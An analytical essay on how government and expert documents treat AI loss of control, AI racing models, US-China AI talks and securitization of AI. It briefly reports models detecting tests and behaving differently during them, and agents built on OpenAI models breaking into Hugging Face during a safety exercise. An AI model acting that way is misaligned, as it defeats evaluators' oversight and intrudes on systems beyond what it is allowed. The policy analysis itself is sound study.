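In a short passage on existential risks, the analysts went further and listed "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as threats of human origin that could damage life on a global scale. They called such events improbable and hard to forecast, but thought that identifying them in advance could make countries more resilient. The passage predates the Gladstone report by almost three years, has none of its urgency, and does not explain how AI might run away.

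The council also said that *Global Trends* represented its own perspective, not the agencies' coordinated view. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, closed the group that wrote it, and no edition came out that year. The closure left the US intelligence agencies without the regular public document best suited to covering dangers such as catastrophic AI risk.

### The International AI Safety Report

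The fullest government-commissioned treatment of loss of control is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. It began at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific review of the most capable AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries and several international organizations nominate members of an advisory panel. The writers decide on the content and do not recommend policies.

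Bengio and his colleagues count a failure as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that the systems available when they wrote lacked the abilities this would take but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. They also reported that models had become more likely to detect tests and behave differently during them, so a developer could release a model with dangerous abilities that its tests had missed.

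According to the report, experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but want governments to pay attention because the harm could be as severe as human extinction. Neither RAND nor Bengio's team gave a single probability, but only Bengio's team treated the disagreement among specialists as a finding that governments need to know about and had evidence from newer models to discuss.

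Many governments commissioned the report, but TIME reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition in January 2025, declined to support this one. The report's conclusion about what AI systems could not yet do is based on models from 2025 and should be checked before it is applied to later ones.

### What separates the documents

The table compares the six documents by author, task, readers and period.

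| Document | Authors | Task | Main readers | Period | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone report, 2024 | Private company | Dangers of advanced AI | State Department officials | No fixed limit, but AGI possible by 2030 | A main danger |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | Research centre funded by the government | Six threats to civilization | Homeland Security, FEMA and Congress | 30 years | Discussed, with no compelling evidence found |
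| Homeland Security study, 2024 | Officials | Misuse of AI for weapons | The President | No fixed limit | Outside the task |
| Annual Threat Assessments, 2023–2026 | Intelligence agencies together | Threats to the United States | Congress | Mainly one year | A remark about human control in 2026 |
| *Global Trends 2040*, 2021 | National Intelligence Council | Forces shaping the world | Policymakers and the public | 20 years | A mention of "runaway AI" |
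| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Independent scientists | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Governments | No fixed limit | Discussed at length, with experts divided |

Whether a document discusses catastrophe depends mostly on what its writers were asked to do. Gladstone, RAND and Bengio's team all had instructions that led them to the subject, but the Homeland Security officials did not. The instructions do not determine the conclusion, though, since RAND took up the question at Congress's request and was not persuaded.

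The three longest discussions also come from outside government. Those written by officials are shorter, and the shortest are in documents whose wording all the officials involved had to agree on. *Global Trends* is a partial exception, but it states that it does not speak for the agencies.

Readership explains less of the difference in coverage. RAND's assessment and the Annual Threat Assessments both go to Congress, but only RAND's has a chapter on AI catastrophe.

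The period covered by the threat assessments does not fully explain their content. Agencies that concentrate on the next year will naturally write more about missiles and drug cartels than about AI that does not exist yet, but these agencies also look further ahead. In 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community projected the number of missiles that could reach the United States in 2035. It also described what a quantum computer able to break today's encryption would do to banks and hospitals, though no country has built one. The same assessment covers the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory, which involves no enemy. The agencies could have included a similar paragraph on loss of control within their existing format.

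## Does racing for the lead reduce the danger or increase it?

American strategies mostly assume that the country will be safer if it leads in AI. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think that trying to lead makes it more likely. Both claims could be true, since a long lead would give a country time to be careful, but the country may have to be less careful to get that lead. How dangerous the race is therefore depends a good deal on how close the rivals are and whether they want the same thing.

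### The case that a lead buys safety

The simplest argument that a lead reduces the danger is that it gives a developer time for testing. A developer two years ahead can spend one of those years on testing and still finish first, but a two-week lead is too short for that. Aschenbrenner made the same argument for a comfortable American lead.

A leading country also has more say over how others use the technology. If most of the world buys American chips and models, the US government can attach safety conditions to the sales, though in its strategies it has so far promoted American standards mainly for economic and strategic reasons.

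A lead might help against misuse too. Anthropic's limits on the first release of its Mythos model could only help while nobody else offered a model equally good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, takes a similar view. He called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

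All this rests on the assumption, also found in the American strategies, that rivals will keep building AI if a careful country slows down. That would matter even if the rivals were only somewhat less careful than the country that slowed down.

But a lead only gives a country room to be cautious, and its leaders still have to choose caution. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 instead prioritized speed, ranking delay as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". A national lead may also give individual companies little room for caution, since an American laboratory could be a year ahead of every Chinese company but only weeks ahead of an American competitor.

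### The case that racing uses up the lead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin by presenting the case for racing, which they oppose, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Suppose a country values winning alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race between both at 2 and losing at 1. Racing then gives it 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races.

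Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this gets the payoffs wrong. They argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war, and leaves safety researchers too little time to be effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and expect one country's racing to push others to race. If these drawbacks reduce the value of winning alone from 4 to 2.5, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but should still race if it expects its rival to race.

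*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also divert money and time from safety research, discourage the United States and China from cooperating on it, and encourage secrecy. A laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in a common training method might then keep quiet about it. The paper also warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Even if only some of them did, everyone could be at risk, because the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

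### The Racing to the Precipice model

The standard mathematical treatment comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI and that precautions slow a team down. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
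- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- *Δ* is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

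Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know how capable either of them is, µ and *e* both equal 1, and both teams start with a safety level of 0.8, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. But the risk of disaster also rises by one percentage point in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has reason to cut safety, and the other team can do the same calculation. Both keep cutting until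 the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

The result is a 50% chance of disaster, even though neither team is reckless and both count a disaster as the worst possible outcome. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. In this example the payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both teams had taken full precautions. An agreement that both teams kept would therefore double their expected payoffs, but without one, either team could gain by taking fewer precautions.

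The general formula for this case is *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. Either halving the enmity to 0.5 or doubling µ brings both teams to full safety. With five teams at full enmity, safety falls to 0.2.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level at *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity. If the top two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the lead is 0.3, and at full enmity (*e* = 1) the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team could win by taking almost no precautions, and would choose to. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The second team could still win by dropping its own level below 0.3, but winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3.

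This formula reflects the argument that a lead increases safety, because a leader twice as far ahead takes twice the precautions. Under the same formula, that safety falls quickly as a rival catches up. If the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

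| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams increases the risk in every column. Adding teams usually increases it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than caution. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

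In the model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about their positions, a result that surprised the model's creators. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Among less hostile teams, however, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Spying on a rival's laboratories might therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the countries are and what the spies find.

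### What drives the result, and what later models changed

Nobody knows what value of µ describes real AI development, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also depend on the strong assumptions that the first team takes the whole prize, precautions always slow a team down, and each team decides only once. If second place were worth having, teams would have less reason to take risks. If safety research also made models more useful, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan expects of interpretability research, a team could become both safer and faster.

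The model also makes racing look safer by assuming that every team knows exactly how much danger it adds when it cuts a precaution. Real developers disagree widely about that, and those who think the danger is small will cut more precautions than the model predicts.

The model also takes each team's capability as given. It shows what a team does with a lead, but only a model with more than one round could show what happens when a country spends money to increase its lead and its rival responds.

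*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds of development. In each round, careful teams pay a cost and move at normal speed, while careless teams avoid the cost and move faster. If the race takes 100 steps and careless teams move one and a half times as fast, they finish after 67 rounds, when careful teams are two-thirds of the way through. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the income that teams earn during the race. Two competitors share a market in proportion to their speed, so the careless team in this example would take 60% of it. Carelessness can therefore be profitable long before anyone wins, which is probably closer to how AI companies compete.

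*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people played a game of this sort. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The experiment is only suggestive, because the players weren't running laboratories or governments. But it points to a problem with relying on a lead. The same gap that lets the United States be careful might make China less so, and American precautions would not prevent a disaster caused by a less careful Chinese system.

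*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other changes in its survey of recent models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when more developers share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. This supports the older model's warning about the number of teams. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but they will not race if it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

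That last finding is compatible with the claim that ignorance is safest, because the two models cover different situations. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot make a deal, so knowledge only gives them reasons to skimp on safety. Developers who are trying to hold back together need to see that the others are doing the same.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

All of these models assume that there is a race. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, argued that the race to AGI between the United States and China is largely a story told by Americans. He accepted that China competes hard in AI, but he found no good evidence that its government was making an all-out effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first. He thought the story was useful to companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and dangerous because Americans who believed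 it might start the race they feared.

Chinese policy gives his view considerable support. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI development with a strong focus on applications. That August the government's "AI Plus" plan set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices among people and businesses of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A government that expected a single system to determine the balance of power this century would probably set different targets. Kyle Chan also testified to Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

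Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind behind chatbots, and the Politburo did not define it. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the eventual aim. The state also supports a Beijing institute devoted to general AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, citing projects in Wuhan, argued in 2025 that China was seeking AGI by routes that Americans tend to overlook, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

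People who doubt Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion can also reply that Beijing's present goal matters less than what Chinese companies can do, because the government could adopt the project within weeks if DeepSeek or Alibaba came close to AGI. This is a good reason to watch Chinese laboratories closely, but a weaker reason to race them now, since a visible American crash programme is one of the things most likely to change Beijing's goal.

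Evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly about chips. In November Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip that China may buy under licence. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own supply and were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. A government determined to reach AGI first above all else would presumably buy every good chip it could get. Yet Chinese companies were renting restricted chips abroad, and the Chinese armed forces wanted Nvidia's best products.

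American intelligence agencies judge that China wants first place in AI by 2030, but that doesn't show it is racing to build AGI, because a country could lead in factories, robots and exports without AGI. Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies and researchers want AGI, while the state wants to lead in AI and have it widely used. The state could be pursuing AGI in secret, though the chips and electricity needed are hard to hide.

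A team that underestimates its lead may take unnecessary risks. Suppose, in the two-team model at full enmity, that the leader is 0.6 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead. It will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.6 and still won, and the chance of disaster will be 80% instead of 40%. If it overestimated its lead instead, it would lose the race. Officials who believe that losing to China would itself be a catastrophe will therefore prefer to overestimate their rival, even though doing so can make disaster much more likely.

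### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would try to stop either country from winning such a race. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear either that it would dominate them or that it would lose control of the system. They could respond by spying, then by secret sabotage or open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to race. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

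"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a situation that may soon exist, not as a proposal to attack other countries' AI facilities. It may arise because AI projects are vulnerable and states already have the means to disrupt them. Governments could make the situation more stable, for example by agreeing on what would provoke a response and building large data centres away from cities. The strategy also aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

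Their claim about vulnerability is plausible, since a former special forces operator told the Harris brothers he could disable a data centre cheaply. The comparison with nuclear weapons is more doubtful, and RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned it soon after the strategy came out. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before superintelligence exists, based on a guess about what is happening inside a foreign laboratory.

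In a 2025 article, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a new algorithm could bring a country much closer to superintelligence without any new buildings for a satellite to photograph. Spies might miss the advance, or wrongly report one and set off a war. The threat of sabotage would also encourage developers to hide their work and spread it over many sites, making their progress even harder to judge.

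Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing, but they put more hope in cooperation. Deterrence could also fail if it stopped a sudden bid for dominance but let several countries improve their systems gradually until one of them lost control. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems worried about something like this. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

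### The US-China dialogue on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China began to test whether they could cooperate on AI while competing in it. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first only under the trade mechanism, because Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

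After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use different names for the dialogue but agree on almost everything else. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange was due by November.

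The incident channel is the more practical part. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments would likely use it if an AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in the other country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which in his view makes any cooperation harder.

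On 10 November Bessent described more ambitious plans. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump then announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, but he gave no details,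 as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

No written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The new understanding is much broader but less firm than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, when both governments put in writing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

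By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. But their military officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

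So far the governments have chosen subjects on which cooperation slows neither of them much. A country can report accidents and keep officers in charge of its weapons while developing AI as fast as before. In the racing model's terms, such talks might reduce enmity, and shared testing methods might let developers take precautions with less delay. Neither government has yet shown that it would accept a delay in exchange for an equal one by the other, which escaping the prisoner's dilemma requires. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

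## Why competition dominates these documents

Most of these documents present AI as a competition, and very few mention catastrophe. Each half of that pattern needs its own explanation, because a government can write about rivals and accidents in the same document, much as it prepares for both missiles and hurricanes. There are five main explanations:

1. Rival states really are the larger danger, and governments have judged this correctly.
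2. Strategies exist to direct forces, budgets and alliances, so a danger without an adversary has no natural place in them.
3. Commissions and agencies find the threats that their mandates tell them to look for.
4. Authors and advisers have ties to companies that gain from public spending and light regulation.
5. Experts dispute the evidence for catastrophe, and officials cut disputed claims when they clear a text for publication.

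### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security*, which treats calling something a security threat as an act with consequences, just as saying "I promise" creates a promise. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes a process in which someone with authority tells an audience that a thing they value may not survive, and that the danger is too urgent for normal politics. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or setting aside ordinary rules.

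The theory is about persuasion, so it can't be used to determine whether a danger is real. People may treat something harmless as a security threat if the right person makes the case well, while handling a deadly danger as an ordinary policy matter. The table applies the theory to the two ways of framing AI.

| | Competition framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Presidents, defence secretaries, commissions | Mostly scientists and company heads |
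| To whom | Legislatures, armed forces, allies | Governments and the public everywhere |
| What might not survive | The nation's power and security | Humanity |
| What threatens it | A rival state | AI itself, or people who misuse it |
| Exceptional measures | Waiving rules that slow adoption, a crash AGI programme | Banning some training, international control |

The competition framing has a large advantage because its audience can grant what the speakers want. Congress can fund an AI programme, and a defence secretary can order officers to use a new model, but no legislature can act for humanity. Buzan and Wæver call attempts to rally many countries against a shared danger "macrosecuritization". They thought people identify more lastingly with a nation than with humanity, perhaps because a nation has clear outsiders. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 work Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells follow, concluded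 that such attempts have failed mainly because rival great powers put their own strength first.

Officials can also treat a danger as a risk to manage with precautions and safety margins, rather than as an emergency. This approach is common in AI policy.

### What studies of the texts have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

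Their counts suggest that writers rarely discuss catastrophe and enemies in the same terms. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once. Most of the scientific and technical texts described a danger to humanity as a whole. Some of the government texts were about enemies, and others were about managing risk.

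The clearest contrast within government was between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on AI. "Regulation" made up about 20% of the order's codes and 3% of the report's, while "militarization" made up under 2% of the order's codes and nearly 11% of the report's. The commission referred to China 696 times.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose the texts themselves. Their counts show how people wrote about AI, but cannot show why.

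Studies of civilian policy cover more countries. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* examines the national AI policies of 33 countries using close reading and structural topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document they account for. It identifies six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a close reading of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025, found three patterns, one of which presents AI as an opportunity for human development and economic growth. Governments therefore tell several stories about AI, and competition probably stands out more in security documents than in AI policy generally.

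*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that China's central government, like Washington, treats AI as a security matter, and that it does so to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng traces this partly to old Chinese anxieties about technology and partly to the regime's concern for its own security. *對抗或對話 AI未來發展的挑戰與契機*, a Chinese-language study of American documents by 杜, argues that Washington describes China as a threat to every country's interests so that others will join it in taking precautions.

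### Are rival states the larger danger?

Governments have good reasons to worry about rivals. Even Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is highly critical of talk about a race, dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials also have long experience of rivals who steal secrets and break into networks, but none of losing control of a powerful AI system.

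This is enough to explain why competition appears in the documents. But to show that rivals are a larger danger than losing control of AI, a government would have to compare the two. The latest American and British security strategies do not mention loss of control, so they contain no such comparison. If officials have made one, they have not published it.

The 2025 US strategy is much milder about rivals than its predecessors. In *Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short comments from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Aaron David Miller writes that the strategy minimizes competition between great powers, and James Acton says it presents relations with China in almost exclusively economic terms. Yet the White House still counted American leadership in AI among the country's vital interests, now mostly for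 the sake of prosperity, which suggests that fear of China is not the main reason for the competition framing.

African countries provide another test, since none of them is trying to beat a military rival to the most powerful AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation? (2026)* covers the AI strategies of 13 African states and the African Union. It describes one group, the "Development Champions", that presents AI mainly as a source of growth and pays limited attention to risk. The comparison is imperfect because these are civilian documents, but it suggests that a government can neglect the dangers of AI even when it has no rival.

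Prestige may also matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a review of the academic literature, discusses Barnhart's work on how prestige drove the American and Soviet space programmes and might drive the United States and China now. The review also finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many uses besides weapons, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

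Judgements about rivals can also be partly self-fulfilling. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers. But they feared that a race, or the belief in one, would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to help describe AI development in ways that encouraged cooperation.

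A year later, a commentary that CNAS (2019) published in *Foreign Affairs* went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush out unsafe systems. More recently, Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quoted Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calling the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". If these arguments are right, a government that correctly believes its rivals are racing could be partly responsible for the race.

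### Dangers without an adversary

Security strategies can include dangers that no enemy causes, such as climate change and pandemics. In 2007 a board of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier" because it would worsen existing conflicts. In January 2008 a defence act required the Pentagon to plan for the effects of climate change, and President Obama called it an "urgent and growing threat" in his 2015 strategy.

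Pandemics became a security issue in a similar way. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the UN Security Council declared the disease a threat to international peace and security, and Obama sent troops to help build treatment centres. Japan's 2022 strategy and Britain's 2025 strategy both cover disease and climate change.

In these cases, people with authority explained what the danger meant for existing institutions. A navy has to protect its bases from rising seas, and an army can build hospitals. The dangers often involved enemies as well. The generals worried about climate change partly because it could cause wars, and in 2017 the first Trump administration discussed natural disease outbreaks together with biological attacks.

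The same history shows that a danger can later be dropped from security strategies. In its 2025 strategy, the White House rejected "the disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies", which it said threatened the United States and subsidized its adversaries. In the terms of securitization theory, the administration presented climate policy itself as the threat and linked it to adversaries. Leonardo Martinez-Diaz, another contributor to the Carnegie collection, writes that pandemic prevention disappeared too. He blames an outlook that extends no further than the next deal.

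The White House defended its narrow list of interests by saying that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". That is a reasonable principle for a strategy, but it doesn't explain why the list included AI standards and left out pandemics, only a few years after Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. The evidence for either danger had not weakened since 2022, but there was a new President, and the President is the most important speaker in these documents.

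Strategies do have room for dangers without an adversary, but judging by these cases, a danger needs some part of government with the means and the motive to take it on. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes British policymakers scrambling to fit AI into existing security frameworks, especially cyber security, after the launch of ChatGPT. An agency that has dealt with attack code for decades can take on models that write it. Britain has researchers and testers working on loss of control, but no large department with forces or a big budget treats it as a main task.

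Time may account for some of the difference. Scientists prominently warned Congress about global warming in 1988, about two decades before the generals' report. Governments have widely discussed loss of control over AI only since 2023.

### What mandates explain

The claim about mandates fits the commissions well. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to watch China, and told the National Security Commission on AI to consider how to advance the technology. With those mandates, neither was likely to conclude that the main danger came from American laboratories.

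Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's structure and mandate shape how it writes about AI, citing the contrast between Biden's order and the AI commission's report. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, also in their sample, complicates this explanation. "Militarization" made up almost 44% of its codes, about four times the share in the commission's report, even though the research service is nonpartisan and has no duty to identify enemies. Both reports covered the same subject, so the question a body sets out to answer may matter more than the kind of body it is.

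The paper also considers whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the texts about enemies came from Donald Trump's first term and most of those about managing risk came from Joe Biden's. But it has too few texts to be sure, and an order Trump issued in 2020 on trustworthy AI in government was closer in style to the Biden texts.

A mandate does not determine a report's findings, as RAND's scepticism about an AI takeover showed, and the China commission had existed for 24 years before it recommended a crash programme for AGI. Mandates also cannot explain the President's own strategy, because the law that requires it names no threats. Congress wrote the commissions' mandates, so a full explanation must also cover why Congress wanted to know about China and not about accidents.

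### Industry ties and the lawsuit over the AI commission

The National Security Commission on AI is the strongest evidence of industry's influence, because several members came from technology companies that stood to gain from the spending it recommended. The commission also tried to work in private. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for the commission's records and notice of its meetings. EPIC sued about two weeks later, alleging that the commission had worked "almost entirely in secret".

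In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), ruling that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so it had to release records on request. In June 2020, he sided with EPIC again in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), ruling that the commission must also announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers.

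The government had claimed an exemption for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden answered that the 15 commissioners were temporary employees of a temporary body. All of them had day jobs, and the full commission met only every other month. According to EPIC (2021), the commission had been forced to hold public meetings and had disclosed thousands of pages by the time of the settlement in July 2021.

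The judge ruled on openness and did not find that any company had shaped the commission's advice. But his ruling allowed a rough test of whether the commission's main conclusion depended on secrecy. The commission published its final report nine months later, after it had begun to meet in public, and still called for the United States to win the AI competition. EPIC itself noted that the report also urged key safeguards on the government's use of AI. So the commission did not need secrecy to reach its main conclusion, although its members and their interests had stayed the same.

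Outside these documents, companies have promoted the idea of a race. Transformer reports that, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the contest with China as at least as consequential as the space race. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)*, OpenAI stressed the need to stay ahead of China when it wrote to the government about the AI Action Plan.

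*Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* argues that officials and AI companies use national security rhetoric to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Some of these people may believe what they say. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* accepts that companies selling services for geopolitical conflict are probably thinking of their profits. But it also finds a deep conviction in the early writings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that the winner of the AI contest takes everything, and that the worst outcome is for an adversary to win.

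Talk of catastrophe can serve companies too. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. If talk of competition and talk of catastrophe can both help the industry, its interests do not fully explain why governments prefer to talk about competition. China is also hard to explain this way, because in Zeng's account the state is mobilizing the companies. Industry's influence is easiest to see when governments go from "we must lead" to "we must not regulate", since the second does not follow from rivalry alone.

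### Disputed evidence and official clearance

Experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe from AI. RAND found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years, and the *International AI Safety Report* found scientists divided. Some critics think governments already give the subject too much attention. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes them for setting up taskforces on frontier AI and preparing for hypothetical systems while overlooking people who suffer from existing ones, such as those near automated weapons. A government that shared this view would be right to leave superintelligence out of its strategy.

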